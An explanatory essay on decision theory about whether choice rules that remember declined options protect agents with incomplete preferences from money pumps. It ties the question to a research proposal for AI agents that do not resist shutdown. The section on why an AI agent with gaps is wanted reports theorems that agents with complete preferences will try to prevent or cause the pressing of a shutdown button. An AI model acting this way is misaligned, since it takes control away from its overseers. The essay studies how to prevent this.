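# Choice rules that remember declined options: do they complete an agent's preferences under certainty and under risk?

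## Preferential gaps and how a sequence of choices exploits them

In decision theory, an agent has complete preferences if, for any two options, it either prefers one or counts the two as exactly equal. Completeness is one of the four basic axioms behind expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk. In this theory, an agent ranks its options by the probability-weighted average value of their outcomes. Some ordinary comparisons seem to break the completeness axiom. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in wartime who must either stay to care for his mother or leave to fight for his country. The student does not prefer either option, and it would be odd to say that he finds them exactly equal, so his preferences have a gap.

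Preferential gaps can leave an agent worse off over a series of choices, even though they look harmless in a single choice. The agent may trade one option for another that it cannot compare with the first, and then trade that for a slightly worse version of the first. Some decision theorists conclude that rational agents have no gaps, and some AI researchers predict that capable artificial agents will close theirs. Others answer that the agent only needs to remember which options it declined and refuse to end up with anything worse. Whether such an agent still has gaps in any useful sense is disputed, and one proposal for building AI systems that do not resist shutdown depends on the answer.

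### Preference, indifference and the sweetening test

The formal definitions start from weak preference. Write X ≿ Y for "the agent likes X at least as much as Y". Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defines the other relations from it in the usual way:

- The agent strictly prefers X to Y if X ≿ Y holds and Y ≿ X does not.
- It is indifferent between X and Y if both hold.
- It has a preferential gap between X and Y if neither holds.

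"Prefers" on its own means strict preference.

Indifference and gaps are hard to tell apart in behaviour, since both leave the agent free to pick either option. Gustafsson points out that replacing every indifference with a gap in an agent that obeys expected utility theory, and changing nothing else, would not make the agent easier to exploit. In practice, the difference shows in how the agent responds to small improvements. A *sweetening* of an option is the same option made certainly better in one respect that the agent cares about, and a *souring* is the same option made certainly worse. Someone who is indifferent between two ten-dollar notes will take whichever comes with an extra cent. Sartre's student has a gap, so offering him a warmer coat if he enlists would bring him no closer to a decision.

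Suppose an agent prefers A+ to A and is indifferent between A and B. If its preferences are transitive, it must also prefer A+ to B. So if the agent shows no preference between A+ and B, it was not indifferent between A and B, and the only remaining possibility is a preferential gap.

That inference assumes that preferences are transitive. Gustafsson discusses a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar (A) and two (B), or between two and three (A+), but who can tell one from three and prefers three. The drinker has no preference between B and either A or A+, despite preferring A+ to A, which is the pattern a gap would produce. Yet the drinker is indifferent in both comparisons with B, so the preferences are complete but intransitive. The test is sound for agents with transitive preferences, but other agents may show the same behaviour because of either a gap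 or intransitive indifference. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, derive the rationality conditions under which tests of this kind reveal incompleteness.

A large enough improvement to one option can end a preferential gap. Gustafsson uses an example from the game theorist Robert Aumann, in which someone compares a cup of cocoa with a lottery between coffee and tea. The person prefers the cocoa if the lottery is very likely to give coffee, but prefers the lottery if it is very likely to give tea. Between these cases, there may be a range of probabilities over which the person has no preference either way, rather than an exact probability at which the preference flips. Gustafsson stipulates that a gap survives some souring of at least one of its two options. He also assumes that a gap that survives souring of one option survives souring of the other,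 reasoning that whatever makes the comparison perplexing should do so from both directions.

Four options are enough for most of the arguments. A+ is better than A, A is better than A−, and B is incomparable to all three. In symbols, with ≻ for strict preference and ∥ for a gap:

A+ ≻ A ≻ A−, and B ∥ A+, B ∥ A, B ∥ A−.

If the agent is offered all four options at once, it may take A+ or B. These are the *maximal* options, meaning that the agent does not prefer any available alternative to them. It may not take A or A−, because it prefers A+ to both. Suppose it takes B. This does not show that it prefers B to A+, since it might take A+ if it were offered the same options again, as Sami Petersen (2023) observes of a similar case in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*.

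A *completion* of these preferences is a complete ranking that keeps every strict preference the agent already has and fills in the gaps. The order of A+, A and A− is fixed, so completions differ only in where they place B. There are seven possible places: above A+, level with A+, between A+ and A, level with A, between A and A−, level with A−, and below A−. An agent that maximises a single utility function must place B in one of these positions, because the function assigns B one number. If the agent has gaps, B has no such position, and the agent's strict preferences are those on which all seven completions agree. Petersen cites a result by Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura that preferences have a complete and transitive completion exactly when they contain no cycle of weak preferences that includes a strict preference.

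### Why anyone wants an AI agent with gaps

AI researchers are interested in preferential gaps because of the shutdown problem, which is to design an agent that shuts down when people press a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Elliott Thornley proved three theorems about it. The first shows that, given some mild-looking conditions on how an agent plans and handles probabilities, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the pressing, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause the pressing. The second shows that an agent with complete and transitive preferences will often have such a preference if it discriminates enough between outcomes to be useful. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between zero and five facts and prefers more facts to fewer, both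 in short trajectories, where shutdown comes early, and in long ones. If its preferences are complete and transitive, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairings of a short trajectory with a long one. The third shows that an agent with complete preferences that will accept less now for more later is in some cases also willing to give something up now to influence the button later. The last two theorems assume completeness, so *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution* (2024), also by Thornley, proposes training agents that violate it. Such an agent would have ordinary preferences between trajectories of the same length and gaps between trajectories of different lengths, so an extra fact or two in the long trajectory would not make it prefer to stay switched on.

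Thornley wants agents that are useful as well as shutdownable, since developers forced to choose between the two may well choose usefulness. An agent that throws away things it values because of its preferential gaps would be a poor product, so a much older argument about rationality bears on the proposal.

### Two money pumps

The money pump began as an argument about cyclic preferences. In an example that Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published in 1955, and that Gustafsson retells, a newly appointed professor has cyclic preferences over three contracts. The dean charges $20 for each swap to a preferred contract. After three swaps the professor has the original contract back and $60 less. Preferential gaps do not create such a cycle. A money pump for gaps instead moves the agent to an option it cannot compare with what it has, and then to a worse version of the original.

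In the *single-souring pump*, which Gustafsson credits to the philosopher Ruth Chang, the agent holds A and may swap it for B. If it does, it may then swap B for A−. In the *single-sweetening pump*, the agent may take A or go on to a choice between B and A+. A myopic agent treats each choice as if it were the only one it would ever make, so at the start of either pump it compares only A with B.

| Pump | Choice | Relation between the options | What a myopic agent may do |
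| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single-souring | Keep A, or swap it for B | Gap | Either; keeping A ends the sequence |
| Single-souring | Keep B, or swap it for A− | Gap | Either |
| Single-sweetening | Take A, or go on to B | Gap | Either; taking A ends the sequence |
| Single-sweetening | Take B, or take A+ | Gap | Either |

Although no move in the table goes against the agent's preferences, two of the routes leave it with an option it likes less than one it could have had. An agent that swaps twice in the single-souring pump finishes with A− when it could have kept A. An agent that takes A at the start of the single-sweetening pump finishes with A when it could have had A+. If the agent settles every gap by tossing a fair coin, it ends the souring pump with A− a quarter of the time and the sweetening pump with A half the time.

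Fixed habits are not much help. An agent that keeps what it has unless the alternative is strictly better never ends with A−, but in the sweetening pump it always stops at A. An agent that always swaps gets A+ from the sweetening pump and A− from the souring pump. One habit avoids both bad endings by looking only at the two options offered: swap A for B every time, and then refuse A− every time. But an agent with that habit, starting from A, acts exactly as if it ranked B above A. The argument for completeness is appealing in large part because an agent whose choices can depend only on the two options in front of it seems to need a ranking to avoid both bad endings.

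Foresight protects the agent from the sweetening pump but not from the souring pump. Suppose the agent knows the whole sequence in advance. Gustafsson thinks it must if its loss is to count against its preferences, since losing to someone who knows more is no sign of irrationality. The agent considers every outcome it can reach and aims for one that is maximal. In the sweetening pump it can reach A, B and A+. It prefers A+ to A, so it rules out A and goes on, and either of the later options is acceptable. In the souring pump it can reach A, B and A−. It rules out A− and may plan to swap once and then keep B. But when the second offer comes, it considers only the outcomes it can still reach. A is no longer among them, and the agent does not prefer B to A−, so both are maximal. It may therefore drop its plan and take A−, which is worse than the A it gave up, even though it planned well.

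### Forcing and non-forcing pumps

A pump is *forcing* if the agent's preferences require every step, and *non-forcing* if they permit every step but at least one is optional. The dean's scheme, run on a myopic professor, is forcing because the professor strictly prefers the new contract at every swap, even at the price. The single-souring pump is non-forcing because the agent can keep A, or keep B once it has it, without acting against any preference. The single-sweetening pump is also non-forcing, because the agent has no preference for A over B and is free to go on.

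Gustafsson remarks that this makes the single-souring pump an implausible way to make money. The would-be exploiter may just end up trading B for A, which need not be in his interest. A designer who wants a competent agent has more reason to worry, since the agent can lose out whether or not anyone profits.

Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if no forcing pump works on it, and opportunistic if it also never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain when its preferences merely permit this. He proves that when outcomes are certain, even a myopic agent with preferential gaps is unexploitable, provided that its preferences have a completion. Each forced step must follow a strict preference, and a chain of strict preferences that led the agent to something worse than its starting point would form a cycle, which a completion rules out. The two pumps instead put in doubt whether an agent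 with gaps is opportunistic.

### From dominated outcomes to completeness

Gustafsson uses the single-souring pump, which is non-forcing, to establish a rule of caution. He then builds a forcing pump on that rule, and his case rests on this second pump.

The argument for the rule starts from the premise that an agent has done something irrational if it gives up A and ends with A−, knowing in advance what choices it faces. Agents act at particular moments, so at least one choice in the sequence must have been irrational. Gustafsson says it was not the choice of A− over B, because A was no longer available and the agent does not prefer B to A−. So the irrational choice was giving up A. Whether that choice was irrational cannot depend on what the agent did afterwards. The agent must therefore keep A whenever the alternative is to move on to a choice between B and A−, even if it would in fact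 have chosen B.

An agent that follows this rule escapes the single-souring pump. Gustafsson then constructs what he calls the Precaution Money Pump. Let A−− be slightly worse than A− and B− slightly worse than B, with gaps everywhere between the A options and the B options. The agent holds A and receives up to four offers in a fixed order: A−, A−−, B and B−. Accepting any of them ends the sequence, and refusing all four leaves the agent with A. It reasons backwards from the end:

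1. At the fourth offer the choice is between A and B−. There is a gap, so it might do either.
2. At the third offer, refusing B could therefore lead to B−, which is worse than B, or to A, which is not better than B. Caution requires it to accept B.
3. At the second offer the choice is in effect between A−− and B. There is a gap again, so it might do either.
4. At the first offer, refusing A− could lead to A−−, which is worse than A−, or to B, which is not better. Caution requires it to accept A−.

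So the agent accepts the first offer and ends with A−, although it could have kept A by refusing every offer. Gustafsson concludes that rationality requires complete preferences. This does not contradict Petersen's proof about forcing pumps, because in Petersen's sense only an agent's own strict preferences can force it, and here the rule of caution determines its choices at the first and third offers.

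The argument depends mostly on the claim that nothing is wrong with choosing A− once A is gone. This claim rests on a principle that Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, which says that whether an agent's present choice is rational depends only on the options it can still reach, not on those it turned down earlier. He considers the reply that an agent at the second choice should assume that its earlier choice was rational, which would oblige it to take B. He rejects this reply because he sees no reason why the rationality of a past choice should matter to an agent that can no longer change it. Someone who does see a reason can block the argument at the start. An agent that refuses A− because it once gave up A doesn't need the rule of caution, and without that rule the four offers do not force it to do anything. At the fourth offer it would refuse B−, because it had already declined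 B, and keep A.

John Wentworth and David Lorell, who write on AI alignment, reached a similar conclusion without relying on a theory of rationality. They model an agent with gaps as a committee. Each member has complete preferences and a veto, and the committee swaps one option for another only if every member gains. Suppose a committee of two holds A and both members prefer A+ to A, but one ranks B highest of the three and the other ranks it lowest. The member who dislikes B vetoes the swap from A to B, and the member who favours B would veto the swap from B to A+. In the single-sweetening pump the committee therefore stays with A, although both members prefer A+. If both members give up those vetoes before any offers arrive, the committee acts on the ranking A+, then B, then A, which is one of the completions. Wentworth and Lorell randomise the commitments so that the bargain is worthwhile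 for both members. They think an agent with gaps has a standing incentive to make such commitments, and that a capable agent can be expected to do so.

The veto is important to this argument because a committee with vetoes behaves like an agent that keeps what it has unless the alternative is strictly better. An agent with preferential gaps need not behave this way. If it knows the sequence in advance and aims for a maximal outcome, it goes past A without first filling any gap. In the discussion beneath Petersen's article, Wentworth suggested that a single agent with incomplete preferences would precommit to act as the members of the bargaining committee would, but he acknowledged that he had never worked through the mathematics.

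Gustafsson's version reaches a conclusion about what rationality requires, and an artificial agent might fall short of that and still work perfectly well. Wentworth and Lorell instead predict what capable systems will do to themselves. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out the general argument from exploitability to such predictions: agents that violate the axioms of expected utility theory are open to exploitation, exploitability interferes with competence, and developers will work hard to make advanced AI competent. Bales rejects the argument as it stands because nobody has produced a money pump for continuity, the axiom that rules out giving any outcome infinite weight. In a footnote, he suspects, against Thornley, that the argument does succeed for completeness if the aim is to model how AI systems behave, but he doesn't defend this.

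### Trammelling

Suppose an agent holds A, swaps it for B, and then refuses A− because it remembers giving up A, which is better than A−. This agent avoids exploitation in the single-souring pump. It also doesn't act against any of its preferences, since it was always free to choose B over A−. Thornley's Caprice Rule and Petersen's Dynamic Strong Maximality are two attempts to turn this idea into a general rule.

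But an observer who repeatedly watched only the second choice would see the agent always take B and never A−. An agent that ranked B above A− would do the same. The gap between B and A− was supposed to leave both options open, but at this point in the sequence only B is open.

Petersen named this worry the *trammelling concern*. It is the objection that an agent with incomplete preferences that follows a rule like his will, in certain sequences of choices or after enough of them, come to behave like an agent with complete preferences. Others now use the term, but it has no earlier history in decision theory. Wentworth mentioned in his post *What's hard about the shutdown problem* that he had learned it from Petersen's article, and Petersen replied in a comment that it was not a standard term and that he had made it up.

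Trammelling, in its broad sense, happens when a sequence of choices makes an agent act as if it had filled some or all of its gaps. Petersen and Wentworth test for it differently. Petersen asks whether repeated choice shrinks the set of options the agent is permitted to choose. Wentworth cares about the preferences an observer would infer from what the agent actually does, because an agent that works to keep its shutdown button unpressed is a problem whatever else it was once permitted to do. On both views, an agent that refuses A− after giving up A has escaped the pump, but they differ on whether it has also closed the gap.

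## Rules that forbid ending below a declined option

Under Thornley's simplest proposal, an agent with preferential gaps will not settle on any option that it strictly disprefers to one it has turned down. In the single-souring pump, the agent may keep A or swap it for B. If it swaps, it has turned down A, which it prefers to A−, so it must keep B.

The policy restricts choices only on the basis of options already turned down, so it doesn't help in the single-sweetening pump. The agent has turned down nothing when it makes its first choice, so the policy lets it take A and lose the chance of A+.

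It is also unclear what counts as turning down an option. In Gustafsson's dual-souring pump, which he credits to the economist Peter Hammond, the agent first decides whether to choose between A− and B or between A and B−, where B− is slightly worse than B. An agent that goes to the choice between A− and B has refused a choice that included A, but not A itself. If that doesn't count as turning A down, the policy lets the agent end with A−.

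The policy sometimes forbids every available option. Suppose the agent gives up A by mistake and can then choose only A− or the even worse A−−. The policy forbids both because the agent prefers A to each of them.

### The Caprice Rule

Thornley's Caprice Rule applies to whole sequences of trades. A set of utility functions represents the agent's preferences. The agent prefers Y to X if every function ranks Y at least as high as X and at least one ranks it higher. Two functions are enough for A+, A, A− and B. Both rank A+ above A and A above A−, but one ranks B highest and the other ranks it lowest. The rule forbids any sequence of trades that ends in X if another available sequence ends in something the agent prefers to X. The agent then chooses arbitrarily or at random among the remaining sequences.

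In the single-souring pump, the agent can keep A, swap once and end with B, or swap twice and end with A−. Both functions rank A above A−, so the rule forbids swapping twice and allows the other two sequences. In the dual-souring pump, it allows the sequences that end in A or B. The rule compares where the sequences end, so it gives this result even though the agent never had the chance to refuse A directly.

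The Caprice Rule protects the agent in the single-souring pump only if the "available" sequences include those that were open at the start. At the second choice, the agent can no longer reach A. The sequences still open end in B and A−, and a rule that compared only those two would allow both. Thornley evidently intends the rule to count the earlier sequences, because he derives the one-sentence policy from it. He also derives a forward-looking policy: if the agent will be able to settle on Y later, it will not settle on anything worse than Y. This policy keeps the agent from settling on A in the single-sweetening pump.

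Wentworth objected that an agent can plan ahead and still not know which trades it will be offered. Thornley replied with an example in which an agent that swaps A for B has a 50% chance of then being able to swap B for A+. If the agent expects to accept that second swap with probability p, swapping A for B amounts to a lottery that gives A+ with probability 0.5p and B otherwise. If the agent prefers either A or the lottery, it takes the one it prefers. If it has no preference, neither choice is a mistake. The agent's preferences among A, B and A+ do not determine how it ranks A against the lottery, or whether it ranks them at all, so the reply depends on how an agent with gaps in its preferences compares lotteries.

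### Strong Maximality

Petersen wanted a rule precise enough to prove theorems about. He started from a rule for single choices that Bradley (2015) proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* to replace two more familiar rules, *Optimality* and *Maximality*. Optimality permits an option only if the agent likes it at least as much as every other available option. An agent with a gap between A and B likes neither at least as much as the other, so Optimality permits neither. Maximality permits an option if the agent does not strictly prefer any other available option to it. It handles gaps well, but Bradley argues that it goes wrong when preferences are not transitive.

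Bradley's example is a teacher who ranks three students on approximate scores. Ann has 80–90 in maths and 60–70 in English, Bob has 56–65 and 66–75, and Carol has 75–85 and 55–65. The teacher treats two students as level in a subject if their ranges overlap. Ann ranks above Bob because she is clearly better at maths and level with him in English. Bob and Carol are each clearly better in one subject, so the teacher ranks them equal. Ann and Carol are level in both subjects, and the teacher does not rank them against each other. Transitivity would require the teacher to rank Ann above Carol. Bradley thinks the teacher may do so but does not have to.

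He therefore replaces transitivity with a weaker condition that the economist Kotaro Suzumura introduced. Preferences are *Suzumura consistent* if, whenever X₁ ≿ X₂ ≿ … ≿ Xₙ, the agent does not strictly prefer Xₙ to X₁. In other words, no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one. This is the condition for preferences to have a completion, and the teacher's ranking satisfies it.

Now suppose the teacher must pick one of the three for a prize. Maximality permits Ann or Carol, since the teacher ranks nobody above either of them. Bradley objects that Carol is exactly as good as Bob, and Bob is out because Ann is better. His rule, *Strong Maximality*, works by elimination:

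1. Remove every option to which the agent strictly prefers another available option.
2. Remove every remaining option that is indifferent to one already removed.
3. Repeat step 2 until it removes nothing more.

The agent may choose anything that is left. Let S be the set of available options, and let ∼ mean indifference. Let E₀ contain every x in S such that y ≻ x for some y in S. For each k ≥ 1, let Eₖ contain every x in S such that x ∼ y for some y in Eₖ₋₁. The permitted set C(S) contains the options in S that are in none of E₀, E₁, E₂ and so on. In the prize case, step 1 removes Bob and step 2 removes Carol, so only Ann is left.

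Bradley proves that, when there are finitely many alternatives, Strong Maximality always permits at least one option if and only if preferences are Suzumura consistent. He anticipates the objection that his rule indirectly brings back transitive indifference, since it either permits all the options linked by a chain of indifferences or rules them all out. He offers the elimination procedure to ease this worry, but it permits the same options as his original definition, so it gives someone who thinks Carol should still be eligible no new reason to accept the rule.

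Strong Maximality and Maximality permit the same options when an agent's preferences are transitive. The preferences over A+, A, A− and B are transitive, so in the single-souring pump, an agent that applies Strong Maximality afresh after swapping may still take A−, as it may under Maximality.

### Dynamic Strong Maximality

DSM adds memory to Strong Maximality. In the summary of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen says that under this rule the agent picks any currently acceptable plan that was not strictly dominated earlier by another currently acceptable plan.

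Whether a surviving plan is "dominated" has to depend on how the surviving plans stood earlier. At the start of the single-souring pump, the plan leading to B was acceptable and the plan leading to A− was not. "Dominated" cannot mean that the agent directly preferred one surviving plan to the other. After the swap, the surviving plans lead to B and A−, and the agent never preferred B to A−. It preferred A to A−, but no surviving plan leads to A. If domination required a direct preference between surviving plans, the rule would let the agent take A−, and Petersen's theorems would be false.

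For a tree without chance events, a version of the rule that makes this comparison can be written in two conditions. Let C(n) be the set of plans available at choice point n whose outcomes are strongly maximal among all the outcomes the agent can still reach from n. A plan p is permissible at n if and only if:

- (a) p is in C(n); and
- (b) there is no plan q in C(n) and no earlier choice point m such that q was in C(m) and p was not.

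At the first choice of the single-souring pump, C contains the plans that lead to A and B. Condition (b) has no effect yet, because there is no earlier choice. At the second choice, C contains the plans that lead to B and A−. Of these, only the plan that leads to B was in C at the first choice, so (b) removes the plan that leads to A−.

| Rule | First choice: A or B | Second choice, after swapping: B or A− | Possible results |
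| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong Maximality, applied afresh at each choice | Either | Either | A, B or A− |
| Thornley's policy | Either | B | A or B |
| Caprice Rule, judged from the start | Either | B | A or B |
| DSM | Either | B | A or B |
| Gustafsson's rule of caution | A | Not reached | A |

Since (b) applies only to plans that have passed (a), an agent following DSM never takes an option when it prefers another that is still available. Petersen describes (b) as a partial tie-breaking rule. DSM also avoids the one-sentence policy's problem after a mistake. An agent that can only have A− or A−− may take A−, because condition (a) removes A−− and leaves no acceptable rival that could block A−.

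DSM also protects the agent from the Precaution Money Pump, in which it holds A and is offered A−, A−−, B and B− in turn. Only A and B are strongly maximal at the start, so the agent refuses A− and A−−, may accept B, and refuses B− if it reaches that offer. It ends with A or B, whereas Gustafsson argued that it would accept A− at the first offer.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Agents that judge plans by the same rule can still use those plans differently as they move through a tree. Decision theorists distinguish several approaches, and Petersen gives separate results for three of them because the same preferences can lead to different behaviour under each. His Proposition 1, the earlier result about myopic agents and forcing pumps, does not involve plans.

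An example shows how the three approaches differ. Someone stranded without money asks a stranger for a loan. The stranger judges character well and lends only to people who plan to repay. The borrower would like to get the loan and repay it, but once he has the money he will prefer to keep it.

- A *naive* agent picks the best plan available now and takes the next step in it, without asking whether it will carry out the rest. The borrower plans to repay, gets the loan, thinks again and keeps the money.
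- A *sophisticated* agent predicts what it will do later and chooses now in the light of that prediction. The borrower sees that he would not repay, so he does not count on a loan that depends on his repaying.
- A *resolute* agent picks the best plan at the start and carries it out, even if it comes to prefer something else along the way. The borrower gets the loan and repays it.

Petersen's Proposition 2 shows that, when outcomes are certain, DSM prevents an agent with gaps from drifting from B to A−, even if it chooses naively, thinking again at every step. Without DSM, naive choice seems the least promising approach for such an agent, because it could drift this way without noticing. With DSM, if the agent accepts a plan now, it will still accept that plan later, as long as it can still follow it. If it accepts some continuation later, it would also have accepted the plan containing it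 earlier.

The proof depends on a property called *Set Contraction*: an option that is permitted from a large set is still permitted from any smaller set that contains it. Strong Maximality has this property, because taking away rivals never creates a new reason to eliminate an option. With the two conditions above, the argument has three steps:

1. The agent starts on a plan p that is strongly maximal in the whole tree.
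2. As the agent follows p, the set of reachable outcomes shrinks but still includes the outcome of p. By Set Contraction, p satisfies (a) at every later point. It also satisfies (b), because it was acceptable at every earlier point.
3. Suppose another plan q is permissible at some later point. If q had been unacceptable at an earlier point, then p, which was acceptable there and still is, would have blocked q under (b). So q was acceptable all along.

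The agent can therefore switch plans as often as it likes, as long as each plan is permissible. Petersen concludes that the agent can reach every outcome that is strongly maximal in the whole tree, and no others. The agent never ends with something worse than an outcome it could have reached, so it is opportunistic as well as unexploitable.

To extend this to trees with chance events, Petersen defines three conditions for his proofs. *Material Planning* treats a plan as a list of instructions of the form "if this happens, do that" and values it by weighting what follows each event by the event's probability. An agent with gaps needs one such value for each of the utility functions that represent its preferences. *Preference Stability* requires the agent to rank the same continuations the same way as it moves through the tree. *Plan-Independent Probabilities* requires that an event's probability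 not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. A coin toss normally satisfies this condition, but the stranger's decision to lend does not.

Proposition 3 is the counterpart of Proposition 2 for trees with chance events that satisfy Plan-Independent Probabilities. The restriction is not due to preference gaps, since the naive borrower abandons his plan even if his preferences are complete. DSM would not prevent this, because (b) applies only to choices between plans that are still acceptable, and his original plan is no longer acceptable now that he strictly prefers to keep the money.

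### Backward induction with gaps

Sophisticated agents normally use backward induction. They work out what they would do at the last choice, use that prediction to decide what to do at the one before it, and so on back to the start. This method doesn't work where there is a gap in the agent's preferences, because the agent can't use them to predict what it will choose there. Wlodek Rabinowicz proposed handling such gaps by *splitting*. At each point where the agent might go either way, it divides the decision problem into parts, each assuming a particular choice at that point. It solves every part and then picks the solution it likes best.

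The single-souring pump has two cases, depending on what the agent would do at the second choice. If it would take A−, the best it can do at the first choice is keep A. If it would keep B, it may either keep A at the first choice or swap it for B. The solutions across the two cases are therefore A and B, but not A−.

Splitting is still not enough for every Suzumura consistent agent (Petersen, Proposition 4). Petersen attributes this to the local comparisons made in backward induction and to Strong Maximality's violation of a property called *Set Expansion*. Under Set Expansion, if two options are both permitted from a small set, then either both or neither are permitted from any larger set that contains it.

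Suppose an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but has a gap between X and Z. Its preferences are Suzumura consistent but not transitive. It can take Z at once or go on to a choice between X and Y. Working backwards, it predicts that it would choose X over Y, so its first choice is in effect between Z and X. It has no preference between those two, so it may take Z, even though it could have had Y, which it prefers to Z. This can happen because it rules out Y before comparing anything with Z. Strong Maximality permits both options from the set {X, Z}, but only X from {X, Y, Z}.

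DSM avoids this because condition (a) compares Z with everything the agent can reach from the first choice, including Y. X eliminates Y, Y eliminates Z, and the agent goes on to X. More generally, when outcomes are certain, a Suzumura consistent agent that combines DSM with backward induction and splitting reaches a strongly maximal outcome (Proposition 5). Set Contraction matters here too, because it ensures that an outcome that is strongly maximal in the whole tree survives every comparison at later choices and is still a candidate when the agent reasons back to the first choice.

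The example for Proposition 4 depends on intransitive preferences. If preferences are transitive and there are no chance events, splitting alone picks out a good plan. Any dominated outcome is worse than some undominated outcome. Backward induction never discards an undominated outcome, so that outcome remains in the final comparison and rules out the dominated one. But the agent still has to carry out the plan, and at a gap its preferences give it no more reason to follow the plan than to abandon it.

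Petersen's Proposition 6 extends the sophisticated result to chance events without assuming Plan-Independent Probabilities. It therefore covers problems like the loan, and variants of Newcomb's problem in which a predictor fills a transparent box according to what it expects the agent to do on seeing the contents. In this general case, the agent chooses among its *feasible* plans, which are the ones it would carry out. The proposition shows that gaps in a sophisticated agent's preferences do not make it do worse by those preferences. Such an agent can still lose out because some better plans are not feasible for it. The sophisticated borrower, for example, doesn't get the loan, although he would have been better off as someone who repays.

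Petersen gives no formal proof for resolute agents because he thinks the result follows from the definition. An agent that carries out its original plan never follows one that was suboptimal from an earlier point of view. He notes that AI alignment researchers often discuss an informal version of resoluteness, which they call "updatelessness".

### Must an agent with gaps be resolute?

Thornley says that agents with incomplete preferences must be resolute to avoid money pumps. He accepts that sophisticated agents avoid exploitation in the single-souring pump, but says, citing Gustafsson, that they pursue dominated strategies in other pumps. Petersen thinks that backward induction with DSM is enough to avoid money pumps. The two claims seem to conflict, since textbooks present sophistication and resoluteness as rivals.

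Much of the conflict comes from two different ideas of a sophisticated agent. Gustafsson's sophisticated agent makes each choice by considering only the outcomes it can still reach, and it knows in advance that it might do anything at a gap. The dual-souring pump defeats this agent because it might take A− if it goes to the choice between A− and B, or B− if it goes to the choice between A and B−. The rule of caution doesn't help, because both routes carry the same kind of risk. A sophisticated agent that follows DSM faces the same two routes but knows that it will take B on the first and A on the second, because A and B were the strongly maximal outcomes at the start.

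Gustafsson distinguishes six ideas of resoluteness, two of which matter here. On the *Counter-Preferential Approach*, the agent sticks to its plan even when it prefers to leave it, as the resolute borrower does when he repays. On the *Conservative Approach*, which Gustafsson takes from Rabinowicz, the agent sticks to its plan as long as it does not prefer to leave it. The Conservative Approach is enough to protect an agent with gaps from the money pumps for completeness, because the bad step in those pumps is always between two options with a gap between them. Gustafsson agrees that this approach would block the Precaution Money Pump if rationality required agents to follow it.

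DSM is slightly more permissive than the Conservative Approach. In the Precaution Money Pump, a conservative agent that has adopted the plan of keeping A must refuse B at the third offer. An agent using DSM may accept B, because the plan of taking B was also acceptable at the start. Neither agent takes B− at the fourth offer.

So Thornley is right that the agent has to carry something forward from its earlier choices, and Petersen is right that it never has to act against its present preferences. Petersen's agent uses backward induction, but at gaps it does roughly what a resolute agent of the conservative kind would do. Both positions reject Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the agent can still reach.

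### Should a declined option matter?

Two agents with the same preferences each hold B and can swap it for A−. The first gave up A to get B, and the second received B as a gift. DSM forbids the first agent to swap but permits the second to do so. Yet both can bring about the same outcomes and rank them the same way, so it is hard to see why only one should be allowed to swap.

Gustafsson raises this objection to the Conservative Approach. Suppose an agent planned to keep A in the Precaution Money Pump and has reached the fourth offer, where it can keep A or take B−. When it made the plan, it did not prefer A to B−. It ruled out B− only because it could have had B, which is no longer available. Gustafsson concludes that it would not be irrational for the agent to drop the plan and take B−. In the single-souring pump, he calls the chance of A that the agent has lost by the second choice a sunk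 cost.

People usually think it is a mistake to act on sunk costs when this means choosing something they now like less, such as sitting through a dull film because the ticket was expensive. DSM never leads to this, because the agent can refuse A− only in favour of something it likes no less. Gustafsson accepts the corresponding point about the Conservative Approach. His argument shows that taking A− would be permissible, but not that refusing it would be wrong. So even by his standards, an agent that always refuses A− does nothing irrational at that moment.

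Gustafsson objects to such an agent's earlier choice. His rule of caution forbids giving up A in the single-souring pump even if the agent is certain that it will keep B. He considers an agent that always settles gaps in its preferences by a fixed tie-breaking rule, and holds that certainty about the rule makes no difference because his argument does not depend on what the agent believes. This result is odd because an agent that always follows DSM will end with B, which it likes no less than A. Gustafsson must still call the first swap irrational because of a second swap that the agent knows it will never make.

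Gustafsson and his opponents can agree that swapping twice is a mistake but disagree about which swap was wrong. Besides appealing to Decision-Tree Separability, he argues that the first was wrong because an agent that ends with A− should regret giving up A, since at the second choice it only turned down B, which it did not prefer to A−. But the first swap causes no loss without the second, so a defender of DSM can blame the second for completing the bad sequence.

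A defender could instead try to keep Decision-Tree Separability by describing outcomes in more detail. Getting A− after giving up A would then be a different outcome from just getting A−, and the agent could prefer B to the first but not to the second. Gustafsson replies that, without some limit on such descriptions, any sequence of choices could count as rational. He would treat two outcomes as different only when it is rational to care about the difference between them, and he thinks it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about having been money pumped.

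Gustafsson contrasts this with an example from the economist Mark Machina, in which a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which child gets it but would rather toss a coin than choose. If Abigail wins the toss, the mother then prefers to give her the treat. The toss still matters to the mother, but he attributes this to fairness, which is part of the outcome she cares about. DSM does not require the agent to care about its history in this way. It leaves outcomes and preferences unchanged and puts the memory into the choice rule, so it explicitly violates Decision-Tree Separability.

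### Thornley's reply and what it leaves open

Thornley does not find the objections to resolute choice compelling in this setting, for two reasons. First, he wants to know what advanced artificial agents will do, not what rationality requires of them. Second, the agents he has in mind satisfy all the standard axioms of expected utility theory except completeness.

His second reason is stronger than it may look. Philosophers often invoke resolute choice to defend agents with cyclic preferences, and those agents may have to act against their preferences to stick to a plan. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can keep A only by refusing C when offered it, even though it prefers C. Gustafsson's objection that it is irrational to choose against one's own preference applies to that agent, but not to one whose only unusual feature is a preferential gap between B and A−.

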